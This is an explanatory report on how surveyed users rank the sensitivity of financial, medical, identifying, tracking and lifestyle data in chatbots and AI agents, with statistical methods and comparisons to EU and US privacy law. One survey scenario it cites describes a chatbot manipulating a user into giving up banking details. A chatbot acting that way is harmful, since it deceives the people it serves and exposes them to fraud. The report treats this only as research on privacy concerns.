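# How people rank the sensitivity of financial, medical, tracking and other data in consumer AI assistants

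## What data do consumer AI assistants collect, and how is its sensitivity measured?

A consumer AI assistant is a program that people use for everyday tasks such as looking something up, drafting a letter, turning off the lights or booking a trip. These programs can do more for users they have more data about, so they collect many kinds of personal data, from tastes in music to bank logins. People treat these kinds differently. Someone who happily tells a chatbot about a favourite film may hesitate to share a diagnosis and refuse to type in a card number. Researchers study these differences by asking people to rate kinds of data, then use the ratings to rank the kinds by sensitivity. Companies and lawmakers can use the ranking to decide which data need the most protection, provided they know what the ratings measure.

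Assistants come in three kinds. A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, answers spoken requests through a speaker or a phone. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, holds a conversation, usually in writing, and runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. An agent also acts on the user's behalf. According to *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis by the US privacy organisation EPIC, an agent breaks a request into steps and uses outside tools, including other apps and websites, to work through them.

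ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Agents reached large numbers of ordinary consumers only in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched an agent named Muse in September, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that about a quarter of them use it on any given day and that shopping is the most common use (Meta, *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). OpenAI's rival product, Dots, is part of ChatGPT and can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user gives it access to. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and brought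 it to Europe for the first time (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

### How the data reach the assistant

The most obvious data that assistants collect is what users say, type or upload. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, lists photos and videos alongside typed prompts among the things Google collects through Gemini. Add-on apps on voice assistants can also ask for data aloud. Users at least know about each item they share in these ways, but they often share more than they planned to in order to complete a task, as when someone pastes a whole employment history into a chatbot to get help with a CV.

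When a user gives an assistant permission to read an account, that one decision opens everything in it. An inbox contains receipts, appointment letters and messages from other people, most of which the user has long forgotten. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a choice between letting the agent only read mail and letting it send mail too. According to PolitiFact, Google's "smart features", which use the content of emails to help write new ones, are on by default in the US.

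Connected apps add new data created by the assistant's actions, such as orders, payments and bookings. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse needs links to financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps, as well as email and calendar, to do its job. Zuckerberg said that Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other services, had not seen comparable activity on any other service. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them because a separate secure store holds them, and that one payment option generates a single-use card number. An agent can therefore spend a person's money even if they never typed a card number into a chat, so a survey question about "sharing your card details with an assistant" describes this arrangement poorly.

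Background sensing collects data without a request from the user. A voice assistant's microphone listens for its wake word, and a phone logs its location. Gemini can use call and message logs if the user allows it. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that some agents also report phone notifications, which can contain anything from bank alerts to messages from friends.

The last way assistants collect data is by inferring facts that a person never disclosed. Few people can rate the sensitivity of such a fact if they don't know an assistant can infer it. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which language models deduced people's location, income and gender from text. Connected accounts give a model more data to draw on. In one early test, Muse worked out where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address, according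 to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026). Memory features add still more, since ChatGPT's memory can combine details from past chats with data from connected services, according to Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which examined an earlier OpenAI agent.

An app's privacy disclosure gives a rough idea of the range of data it collects. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted 31 types of data in Muse's disclosure. These are the types Meta says the app may collect, and the count doesn't show how much of each it collects from a given user.

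### Five categories of data

Researchers have no common list of data types. Tran and colleagues asked about 14 individual items. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, merged 42 items from earlier studies into 12 types for a survey of 211 chatbot users in the UK. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *AI is from the devil*, sorted 20 types into four groups. No study mentioned here uses exactly the working categories below.

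| Category | What it covers | Example items |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle data | Habits, tastes and everyday preferences | Hobbies, favourite films, diet, preferred brands |
| Financial data: credentials | Whatever gives access to money | Card number, bank account number, bank login |
| Financial data: behaviour | Whatever describes a person's money without giving access to it | Income, monthly budget, purchases, debts |
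| Medical data | Physical and mental health | Diagnosis, symptoms, test results, therapy notes |
| Identifying data | Whatever singles a person out | Full name, home address, phone number, Social Security number |
| Tracking data | Records of where a person goes and what they do over time | Location history, browsing history, log of journeys |

Financial data need to be split into data that give access to an account and data that describe behaviour, because people respond to the two very differently. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 93.4% of respondents were "not at all willing" to share banking information such as card details with a chatbot, against 28.4% for their monthly budget and purchases. The difference arises because a thief can use a card number to spend the owner's money, but can only learn about the owner from a budget. An average over both kinds of data would describe neither.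 The split does not fully predict willingness to share, however. A credit score belongs with behaviour because it gives no access to an account, yet 50.7% were not at all willing to share theirs.

Some items belong to two categories. A home address identifies a person and also shows where they spend most nights. A pharmacy receipt records a purchase, but the name of the medicine on it may also reveal a diagnosis. Survey answers about such items depend on which category the question brings to mind. For example, a question about "purchases" makes people think of groceries sooner than antidepressants.

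Researchers' groupings also don't match the table's categories. Malki and colleagues' preparatory list puts GPS location with phone number under contact details, and internet usage habits under personality and interests. Zufferey and colleagues have a group called "Lifestyle and Health", so a result for that group mixes data people often regard as harmless with data they often regard as private. A comparison between studies therefore has to go item by item.

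### Four things that surveys measure

*Perceived sensitivity* is how private or risky people say a kind of data is. Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate each of 14 items, including Social Security numbers, emails and chatbot conversations, as "Not Sensitive", "Sensitive" or "Highly Sensitive". They did not specify in the question who would receive the data or for what purpose.

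*Comfort* is how at ease people say they would be if an assistant had or requested the data. A typical question is "How comfortable would you be if an assistant had your location history?" Gumusel and colleagues used a scale from "Very Uncomfortable" to "Very Comfortable", but only for personal information as a whole. They separately asked respondents to tick, from a list, the types of information they were most hesitant to share. This shows how many people object to sharing each type, but not how strongly.

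*Worry* is how concerned people say they are about an assistant having their data, or about that data being leaked or misused. Malki and colleagues described ten situations, including a cyberattack that puts users' chat histories on the internet, and for each one asked, "How concerned are you about this scenario?" Zufferey and colleagues instead asked how concerned people were about each type of data.

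*Willingness to disclose* is how ready people say they are to hand over the data. Malki and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to share each item with ConvoGenie, an invented chatbot, "during a conversation where that information is relevant". They added that wording after a pilot study in which many participants could not answer because they struggled to imagine why a chatbot would need the data.

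That pilot largely explains why one item can rank high on one measure and low on another. Sensitivity is a judgement about the data alone, whereas willingness to share also depends on what people get in return, so a benefit can outweigh the sensitivity. For example, Tran and colleagues' respondents put the state of their health among the most sensitive items on the list, yet 47% of them said they used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice.

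Worry also depends on how likely people think the harm is. Almost nobody in Malki and colleagues' survey would give a chatbot their banking details. When the same people read a scenario in which a chatbot manipulates a user into giving up banking details, 32.7% were very concerned and 17.5% were not concerned at all. Only 64% thought it could happen.

Scales for sensitivity or worry also run in the opposite direction to scales for comfort or willingness, so a reader has to reverse one pair before comparing them. Zufferey and colleagues measured reported habits rather than willingness, asking how often people share each type of data when it is relevant, from "I never share" to "I usually share".

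Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains more generally what a list of data types leaves out. It holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. Five parameters describe the flow: the type of data, the subject (whom the data are about), the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the data move). When a patient tells her doctor about her depression, the data type is a diagnosis, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the data type and subject stay the same, but the sender, recipient and terms change, and most people would call it a betrayal. Asking people how sensitive a diagnosis is specifies one parameter, or at most two, and leaves them to assume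 the rest. Tran and colleagues also tested the theory on chat data, in an experiment that randomly varied these details.

### From ratings to a ranking

Most of these surveys use a five-point scale, on which 1 might mean "not at all willing" and 5 "very willing". The numbers give an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Averages can therefore mislead, and many researchers report medians or the share of people who chose each point. People also use scales differently, so one person's 4 may mean much the same as a warier person's 2.

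The Friedman test avoids both problems. It checks whether the same people rate several items differently, using only the order in which each person ranks them. In the invented example below, four respondents rate their willingness to share three types of data. The rank of each rating within its row is in brackets.

| Respondent (invented) | Card number | Diagnosis | Favourite films |
|---|---|---|---|
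| A | 1 (1) | 3 (2) | 5 (3) |
| B | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) |
| C | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 5 (3) |
| D | 1 (1) | 5 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 9 | 11 |

C is more generous than B throughout, yet the two produce the same ranks. If people saw no difference between the three types, each rank sum would tend towards 8. The test measures how far the sums stray from that. With *n* respondents, *k* items and rank sums *R*, the statistic is

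χ² = 12 / (*n* × *k* × (*k* + 1)) × (sum of the *R*²) − 3 × *n* × (*k* + 1)

In the example, the fraction is 12 / (4 × 3 × 4) = 0.25, the squares add up to 16 + 81 + 121 = 218, and the last term is 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. So χ² = 0.25 × 218 − 48 = 6.5. The largest possible value is 8, which would occur only if all four people agreed on the order.

To judge whether 6.5 is large, researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a value at least that high. Each respondent can order three items in six ways, which makes 1,296 combinations for four respondents, and 54 of those give 6.5 or more. That is about 4%, just under the 5% threshold researchers conventionally use to reject chance as the explanation. The test does not show which items differ, so researchers then compare items in pairs, using a stricter threshold because they are making many comparisons at once. When two items tie, each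 gets the average of their ranks.

The test result was clearly significant in both chatbot surveys. Malki and colleagues obtained a χ² of 1,121.0 across 12 types of data, and Tran and colleagues obtained 2,160.5 across 14. Because χ² grows with the number of respondents (*n*) and types of data (*k*), the larger value does not by itself mean stronger agreement. Dividing each χ² by its largest possible value, *n* × (*k* − 1), puts them on a common scale from 0 (no agreement on the order) to 1 (everyone gives the same order). This gives 0.48 for Malki and colleagues' willingness ratings and 0.55 for Tran and colleagues' sensitivity ratings, so people broadly share a ranking, but many individuals depart from it.

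## How do people rank personal data in general, and does the law agree?

Researchers were surveying how people rank kinds of personal data years before most people had used a chatbot. Few of these surveys mention AI assistants, but they provide the baseline needed to tell whether people withhold a card number from a chatbot because they distrust chatbots or because they would withhold it from almost anyone.

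### A German ranking of 40 types of data

Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Privacy into Perspective*, asked 601 German internet users to rate 40 types of data from 1 ("not sensitive at all") to 6 ("very sensitive"). The researchers did not say who would receive the data or for what purpose, because data shared online in one setting can later turn up in another.

Respondents gave passwords the highest mean rating (5.57), just ahead of financial account numbers (5.55). Passport numbers averaged 4.99 and fingerprints 4.94. Then came GPS location (4.63), home address (4.61) and medical history (4.60), with browsing history (4.33) and medication (4.04) lower down. Height (2.51), hair colour (2.19) and the name of a pet (2.09) had the lowest ratings.

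Location, home address and medical history are effectively tied. Their means lie within 0.03 of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.06, which is roughly how much a mean would vary by chance from one sample to another. Each mean differs from that of account numbers by more than ten times the standard error.

Means also don't show how much people disagree. Answers about passwords clustered near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Sexual preferences had a mean of 3.84 and a standard deviation of 1.77, which is slightly more spread than if everyone had answered by rolling a die. Some people consider their sexual preferences trivial and others consider them among the most private facts about themselves, so the average describes few people well.

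Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues, in *Internet users' perceptions of information sensitivity*, analysed the same survey again after dropping nine people who had given contradictory answers. They used a cluster analysis, which groups items with similar ratings, and got three groups:

- The high group contains passwords, account and card numbers, official numbers such as passport and social security numbers, fingerprints and DNA.
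- The middle group contains location, browsing history, home address, phone number, medical history, medication, income and credit score.
- The low group contains shopping behaviour, sporting activities, alcohol consumption, email address, religion and political affiliation.

People rank financial credentials as the most sensitive and lifestyle data as the least. Financial behaviour, medical data and tracking data mostly fall in the middle. Identifying data span all three groups, with a passport number in the high group, a home address in the middle and an email address in the low one.

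A pet's name came last in these ratings, although websites often ask for it as a security question, so someone who learns it may get into an account. People rate the harm that comes to mind, and many don't think of that one.

### What is stable across countries

The German researchers took 32 of their 40 items from *Information Sensitivity and Willingness to Provide Continua* (Markos, Milne and Peltier, 2017), which surveyed consumers in the United States and Brazil. The shared items made it possible to compare the three countries once the German ratings were converted to the earlier study's ten-point scale.

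Americans gave the highest ratings on average (6.95), Germans came close behind (6.68) and Brazilians rated almost everything as less sensitive (5.55). But people in all three countries ranked the items in nearly the same order. The correlation between rankings was 0.91 for Germany and the US, 0.89 for Brazil and the US, and 0.87 for Germany and Brazil, where 1 would mean an identical order. Markos and colleagues had suggested that people around the world broadly agree on which data are sensitive, and the German results support this, at least for these three countries.

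Most of the exceptions have a practical explanation. Americans rated the Social Security number as the most sensitive item (9.40), while Germans ranked their equivalent eighth (7.94). American institutions use the number so widely that a thief can do a lot with it, and the German one matters much less. A mother's maiden name scored 7.17 in the US and 5.02 in Germany. Germans were more protective of their phone number, their sexual preferences and photographs of their face. Schomakers and colleagues compared the countries' averages without testing whether the differences were statistically significant, so the smaller ones may mean little.

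*An Investigation Into the Sensitivity of Personal Information and Implications for Disclosure* (Belen-Saglam, Nurse and Hodges, 2022) found much the same order at the top in a British survey. Its 491 participants, representative of the UK by age, sex and ethnicity, rated 40 items on the German six-point scale. Passwords received the highest rating from 92% of participants, bank account credentials from 87% and credit card numbers from 83%. These three, along with national ID and passport numbers, formed a separate "very highly sensitive" group.

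Respondents in different countries agree less about the middle of the ranking. British respondents put income, current location, phone number and home address in the second-highest of four groups, alongside diagnoses and mental health, whereas the other samples had rated those four items lower. Credit score was in the high group in the US, Brazil and the UK but in the middle group in Germany. A designer could safely assume that people in any of these countries will treat a card number as more sensitive than a hobby, but not that they will treat their income as more sensitive than their location.

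### Age, gender and attitudes

Age and gender explain little of how people rate sensitivity. In the German data, gender made no significant difference. Age mattered only for the most sensitive items, and a 50-year age gap predicted a difference of about a fifth of a point. *Consumer Privacy* (Markos, 2010), an earlier dissertation on the US and Brazil, found an effect of country but not of age.

Belen-Saglam and colleagues looked at each item separately and found more differences by age and gender. People aged 18 to 24 considered their credit score less sensitive than older people did, perhaps because few of them need to borrow much. They were also less protective of their date of birth, email address and mother's maiden name. Women rated income, weight, criminal records, sexually transmitted diseases and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices online) as more sensitive than men did,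 while men gave higher ratings to smoking habits and number of children.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The researchers checked 40 items against age, gender and education, which makes at least 120 tests, and accepted any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. About six results would pass that bar even if none of the three characteristics mattered. The paper describes 14, so some are likely real, but it is hard to say which.

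A person's general attitude to privacy predicts how sensitive they consider personal data better than any demographic trait does. Germans who said they valued their privacy more than other people do rated all three groups of data as more sensitive, but attitudes, age, gender and education together explained only about a quarter of the variation between people.

### How the recipient changes the answer

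The German question did not specify who would receive the data, and an American survey shows how much that matters. Lee, Egelman and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices*, surveyed 1,782 online workers in August 2014 about a fictional computer worn on the head. Each person read six randomly chosen scenarios in which an app on the device learned something about them and shared it without asking first. They rated their reaction from "indifferent" to "very upset". The scenarios often resemble a company misusing data more than a hacker leaking it.

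Because most people dislike any sharing without permission, the researchers counted only those who chose "very upset". The share was 95.9% for bank account information, 94.8% for a Social Security number, 89.0% for credit card information and 77.7% for medical conditions. It was 61.2% for location tracked to the metre and 63.5% for location tracked to the centimetre. Exercise patterns (38.7%), television viewing (30.2%) and heart rate (27.5%) were near the bottom.

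Respondents were more often upset by disclosure of how much money someone has (84.4%) or how much debt they have (81.1%) than by disclosure of medical conditions, although neither amount gives access to the person's money. Most of the chatbot users surveyed by Malki and colleagues did not rule out sharing a monthly budget, but a chatbot can offer advice in return, while an app can reveal someone's savings to other people without giving them anything in return.

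The scenarios named one of four recipients: friends, work contacts, the public, or the app's own server and nobody else. With human recipients, between 69% and 75% of answers were "very upset", compared with 42% when the data went only to the server. The drop was very uneven:

- Bank account information barely moved, from 94% when the app told friends to 90% when it told only the server.
- Medical conditions fell from 92% with friends to 40% with the server.
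- Location to the nearest metre fell from 92% when the app told the public to 25% with the server.

People seem to fear being embarrassed or judged over an illness, which requires another person to find out, whereas a bank account number is dangerous wherever it is stored. An assistant whose provider keeps the data to itself is most like the server in these scenarios, where the gap in sensitivity between financial credentials and everything else people tell an assistant is widest.

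These figures by recipient are rough because each combination in the scenarios got only about 36 answers, so a figure of 40% could easily be 16 points too high or too low. The fall for medical conditions is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between recipients are too small to interpret. The respondents were also younger than the population, with an average age of 32, and 83% owned no wearable device.

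When Lee and colleagues grouped the items by type of risk, medical information was the least upsetting group, at 47.4%. That group included age, gender and mood as well as diagnoses, and these harmless items pulled the average down.

### Telling a chatbot or a person

The British survey also asked about chatbots, which most people then knew as a customer service tool. Respondents imagined using an online health or finance service and said how comfortable they would be disclosing each of 20 items. The scenarios varied whether respondents were talking to a person or a chatbot and whether they could stay anonymous.

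The setting had the largest effect, nearly ten times as strong as any other in the study. People were more comfortable giving health information to a health service and financial information to a finance service. The effect held for people and chatbots alike. Similarly, in *Sensitivity of Personal Data Items in Different Online Contexts*, a survey of 1,200 UK internet users, people seldom rated data as sensitive if a service needed it to work.

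People were more comfortable telling a human than a chatbot about nearly two-thirds of the items, and they preferred the chatbot for none. In the health setting, they preferred a human for diagnoses, chronic diseases, mental health, sex life and sexually transmitted diseases. In the finance setting, the preference was significant only for income and credit score. Belen-Saglam and colleagues suggest that people want empathy when they talk about their health, and that empathy matters less when they discuss their credit.

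Anonymity made people slightly more comfortable disclosing their sex life or a sexually transmitted disease, but slightly less comfortable disclosing bank credentials.

The design's three factors, with two options each, make eight scenarios, but answers in the pilot got noticeably worse after six, so the researchers dropped two. In both, the chatbot could identify the user. This gap matters for consumer AI assistants, because an assistant with a memory and a linked inbox can also identify its logged-in user. The next section covers surveys of today's chatbot users, which come closer to this situation.

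### Which data the law treats as sensitive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers all personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to process this data, may use it only for a stated purpose, and must secure it in proportion to the risk.

Article 9 adds stricter rules for "special categories" of data. These include data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also include health data, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may not process any of these unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company that handles them on a large scale must also assess the risks in advance and appoint a data protection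 officer.

Bank details, income, home addresses and location are missing from the law's list of special categories, and items on the list often rank low with the public. In Germany, religion and political affiliation fell into the low group. In the UK, whose data protection law has the same special categories, respondents put ethnic origin, religion, political affiliation, union membership and sexual orientation in the lowest of the four groups. Health is the main area where the list and the ratings match.

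Schomakers and colleagues note that a browsing history can count as special category data if it allows conclusions about someone's health, politics or sexual orientation. For location data, a 2002 EU directive requires anonymisation or consent, but it applies mainly to telecoms providers. The researchers called this protection insufficient and expected a proposed regulation to replace the directive, but in 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

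California's lawmakers drew the line elsewhere. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which voters amended in 2020, has a category of "sensitive personal information" that includes most of the European special categories. It also includes:

- Social Security, driver's licence, state ID and passport numbers;
- account logins, and account or card numbers together with the code or password needed to use them;
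- location precise enough to place someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, or about 560 metres;
- the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages, unless the company is the intended recipient.

The last item covers an inbox that an assistant reads, but it does not automatically cover the messages a user types to the assistant. A diagnosis in one of those messages could still count as health data. The protection is weaker than in Europe, because companies can collect the data without asking first. Consumers can tell a company to limit its use of the data to what the service requires, but not when the company handles the data without trying to infer anything about them. This right would probably not apply to an assistant that uses a card number only to pay for an order.

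US federal law protects medical data according to who holds it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. It does not bind ordinary consumer apps, so it protects a test result in a hospital's records but not the copy a patient pastes into a general-purpose chatbot. If the hospital itself supplies the chatbot to its patients, HIPAA normally applies.

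Several states have tried to close this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023 and in force for most companies since March 2024, covers health data held by companies outside HIPAA. These companies need consent to collect more health data than a requested service requires, and signed authorisation to sell it. The act's definition of health data includes health facts that a company infers from other data, as well as location data that could show a person seeking medical care. Consumers can sue under the act, but not under a similar law that Nevada passed in 2023.

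| Category | How people rank it | EU special category? | On California's sensitive list? | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle data | Low | No, unless they reveal health, beliefs or sex life | No, with similar exceptions | Washington, if a company infers health from them |
| Financial credentials | Top in all four countries | No | Yes, with the code or password that gives access | EU duty to secure data in proportion to risk |
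| Financial behaviour data | Income and credit score middle to high, purchases low | No | No | EU duty to secure data in proportion to risk |
| Medical data | Diagnoses middle to high, weight and drinking low | Yes | Yes | HIPAA for insurers and care providers, Washington for most other companies |
| Identifying data | Official numbers top, address and phone middle to high, email low to middle | No, except biometric data used to identify someone | Official numbers yes, name and address no | EU duty to secure data in proportion to risk |
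| Tracking data | Middle to high | No, unless they reveal a special category | Precise location yes, browsing history no | EU telecoms directive, Washington for visits to seek care |

### Why users and lawmakers disagree

When people rate data, many think first of theft. Belen-Saglam and colleagues asked respondents, in an open question, why they consider some information more sensitive, and then sorted the answers by theme. Fraud came up 69 times, identity theft 35 times and discrimination 17 times. Milne, Pettinico and colleagues (2017), in *Information Sensitivity Typology*, had consumers rate 52 types of data separately for physical, psychological, monetary and social risk. Their results help to explain the pattern. People link a social network profile to social and psychological harm, and a credit card number mostly to losing money, which can happen quickly and is easy to imagine.

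European lawmakers chose the GDPR's special categories with discrimination in mind. These are facts that others can use against a person and that are closely tied to basic rights, such as the freedom to join a union or practise a religion. Schomakers and colleagues trace some of this to Germany, where the experience of two dictatorships that used surveillance to control their citizens shaped data protection law and, through it, the European rules. The GDPR deals with theft in its security rules, which apply to all personal data. Article 9 therefore doesn't rank data by every kind of harm, and the absence of card numbers doesn't mean that lawmakers considered them harmless.

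Averaging widens the gap further. Most people in a representative sample don't belong to a group that faces discrimination for its religion or sexuality, so they have little reason to rate those facts as sensitive, and the minority who do have a reason barely change the average. The wide spread of German answers about sexual preferences fits this explanation, but neither the German nor the British researchers reported minorities' ratings separately, which would test it directly. If members of a persecuted religion rated religion as sensitive as a bank login, the low average would be a poor argument for weaker protection.

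The theft explanation and the averaging explanation can both be true. A law can also address both theft and discrimination, as California's does by listing account logins as well as union membership. Financial behaviour data, such as income and debts, are the clearest gap in both lists. A thief can't spend this information, and it isn't a traditional ground for discrimination, but people often guard it about as closely as a diagnosis.

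Schomakers and colleagues considered the mismatch mostly harmless, except for location data, because European law protects all personal data to some degree. They were more concerned about consent, because people can waive even Article 9's protection by agreeing to the processing, and they often agree without understanding what a company can infer from their data.

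## Which data do people hold back from chatbots?

When Belen-Saglam and colleagues asked British people what they would tell a chatbot, most respondents knew chatbots only from customer service. Since then, researchers have run three surveys of people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT. In each one, people guarded the numbers used to open accounts or prove identity far more closely than their tastes and hobbies. They also guarded medical data closely in two of the surveys, but in the third they were more willing to share it than a monthly budget.

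### Who answered, and what researchers asked them

Malki and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used a short screening survey to select UK adults who used an LLM chatbot at least once a month. They left privacy out of the study's title and description to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it. After quality checks, they had 211 responses. About 52% of respondents were women, 72% were under 45 and 70% had a degree. Many were light users, with 46% using a chatbot monthly and only 15% daily. Respondents rated how willing they were to share each of 12 types of data, from "not at all willing" to "very willing", assuming it was relevant to the conversation.

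Gumusel and colleagues posted a survey link on LinkedIn, X and Reddit, then asked friends and colleagues to pass it on. Nobody was paid, and 267 people in the US finished the survey over four months. The resulting sample was young and highly educated, with 61% under 35 and 225 people holding at least a bachelor's degree. The invitations didn't mention privacy, but the consent form described a study of "user privacy concerns in LLM chatbot systems". Everyone saw that form before answering, which may have made them more cautious.

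Respondents picked the types of personal information they were "most hesitant to share with LLM chatbots". They could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17, including income and medical information, and then from a list of 12 favourites, such as a favourite snack, film or family member.

Tran and colleagues used CloudResearch Connect, another paid panel, to look for American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Their 300 respondents had an average age of 36, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by two to one. Three-quarters used ChatGPT weekly or daily. Respondents sorted the 14 kinds of information by sensitivity at the end of the survey, after each had judged 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. Those scenarios may have made chat records seem riskier.

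All three samples leave out people who avoid chatbots because they don't trust them with their information, so the general public is probably more reluctant to share data than these figures suggest.

### The results side by side

The table shows the share of people who gave the most guarded answer in each survey. The percentages measure different things, so comparing the order within a column makes more sense than comparing the numbers across a row.

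| Category | Malki and colleagues, UK: "not at all willing" to share | Gumusel and colleagues, US: among the types they are "most hesitant" to share | Tran and colleagues, US: "Highly Sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle data | Personality and interests 5.7% | Favourite snack 5.3%, film 8.3%, brand 11.7% | Media preferences 6% |
| Financial credentials | Banking information 93.4% | Credit card number 94.8% | Not asked |
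| Financial behaviour data | Budget and purchases 28.4%, credit score 50.7% | Income 28.8% | Purchasing habits 18% |
| Medical data | Health, fitness or medical history 20.9% | Medical information 70.0% | State of health 68% |
| Identifying data | Name, phone number or email address 65.9% | Social Security number 91.4%, phone number 82.8%, postal address 80.5% | Social Security number 98% |
| Tracking data | Not asked | Not asked | Location over time 65%, websites visited 22% |

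Gumusel and colleagues describe their figures for favourites as willingness to share, but the figures measure hesitation. They write that people were generally willing to share data about relationships, such as a favourite family member (35.3%), and less commonly shared a favourite snack (5.3%). However, the questionnaire in their appendix uses the same wording for favourites as for the other list of data, so a tick meant hesitation. If ticks meant willingness, about 95% of people would have kept their favourite snack from a chatbot while only 29% hesitated over their income, which makes little sense. The researchers also report that 59.4% would not hesitate to share any of the favourites, which treats the same answers as hesitation. People were therefore most guarded about their favourite family member and least guarded about their favourite snack.

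Their comparisons between groups of respondents are also hard to use. They interpret a coefficient of 0.062 to mean that men were more likely to share card numbers, but one of 0.070 to mean that people who used chatbots a few times a week were less likely to share device data. Both coefficients are positive and come from the same kind of model, so they should indicate effects in the same direction.

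### Card numbers and budgets

The clearest finding is that people hold back financial credentials more than data about their financial behaviour. In the British survey, nobody was quite or very willing to share banking information, while 43% were at least moderately willing to share a monthly budget and purchases. In the American survey, 94.8% hesitated to share a credit card number and 28.8% hesitated to share their income. The two teams recruited differently and asked different questions in different countries, so the wording of one survey is unlikely to explain the gap.

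Telling people to assume the data was relevant did little to make them share banking information. A chatbot can give better advice if it knows what someone spends on rent and food, but a card number doesn't help. An agent that buys things needs a way to pay, but none of the three teams asked about that case, so their figures don't show how people feel about letting an agent spend their money.

Sensitivity also varied within financial behaviour data, as the British respondents guarded a credit score much more closely than a budget. They may dislike revealing a number that lenders use to judge them, or they may link it with identity theft, but Malki and colleagues didn't ask for reasons.

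The low figure for income is surprising, because Americans in the study of wearable devices were more often very upset by the disclosure of how much money someone has than by that of a medical condition. One possible explanation is that the study's scenarios often involved disclosure to friends or colleagues, who might judge a person by their wealth. Another is that people asked what they are "most hesitant" to share may leave income unticked when it is on the same list as a Social Security number, even if they would rather not share it.

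Tran and colleagues did not ask about bank or card details. The closest item they asked about was purchasing habits, which 18% called highly sensitive and 33% called not sensitive at all.

In the British data, women had much lower odds than men of being willing to share banking details, and people who used chatbots for personal admin had about ten times the odds of those who didn't. But only 14 people (6.6%) were willing, which is too few to support conclusions about groups.

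### Why medical data ranks high in America and low in Britain

In the American surveys, 70.0% of respondents hesitated to share medical information and 68% called the state of their health highly sensitive. Only 20.9% of the British respondents ruled out sharing their health information.

Some of this difference depends on which answers count as reluctance. "Not at all willing" is the strictest answer on a five-point scale. Another 31.7% of the British respondents were only "slightly willing" to share health data, and including them raises the reluctant share to 52.6%. That is much closer to the American figures, but health ranks eighth out of 12 either way, just below budget and purchases.

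The wording of the British item may have lowered its place in the ranking. It covered "health, fitness, or medical history", so someone could have answered with a running plan in mind. The American items, "medical information" and "state of health", are more likely to suggest an illness. Even a narrower item covers a lot, from a sprained ankle to an HIV test. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people rate how likely they would be to share "your medical data" with a chatbot separately for less and more sensitive health scenarios. The three surveys here don't separate the two.

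Nationality explains little. When Belen-Saglam and colleagues asked British people how sensitive various data were, without saying what the data would be used for, diagnoses and mental health fell in the second most sensitive of four groups. British people consider medical data sensitive, so something about the later survey must have made them readier to share it.

Differences between the samples are also a weak explanation. The consent form in the survey by Gumusel and colleagues may have made respondents cautious, but they were fairly relaxed about income, religion and sexual orientation. Tran and colleagues recruited from a paid panel, much as Malki and colleagues did, and their respondents used chatbots more often but still put health near the top.

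That leaves the assumption of relevance, which only Malki and colleagues included. It probably matters most for data that improve the answer. Describing symptoms gets people better advice, while giving a phone number usually doesn't. Consistent with this, the guarded share is 49 points lower in the British survey than in the American hesitation survey for medical data, 17 points lower for contact details and almost the same for bank or card details. Relevance also had the largest effect in the survey by Belen-Saglam and colleagues, where people were more comfortable giving health information to a health service.

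In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), 80 older adults rated how comfortable they were with a care assistant using or sharing their data. Their comfort with a given type of data depended partly on who would receive it.

None of the three teams tested the effect of the relevance wording by giving it to only a random half of one sample. The pilot that led Malki and colleagues to add the wording involved only five people, so there are no earlier results to compare. For now, the British figure is probably the better guide to what people with a health question will type, and the American figures to how they feel about the data in general.

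### Contact details

People were more reluctant to share contact details than medical data in the two surveys that covered both. In the British survey, 65.9% were not at all willing to share details such as their name, phone number or email address, about three times the proportion for health data. In the American survey, 82.8% were hesitant to share a phone number and 80.5% a postal address, compared with 70.0% for medical information.

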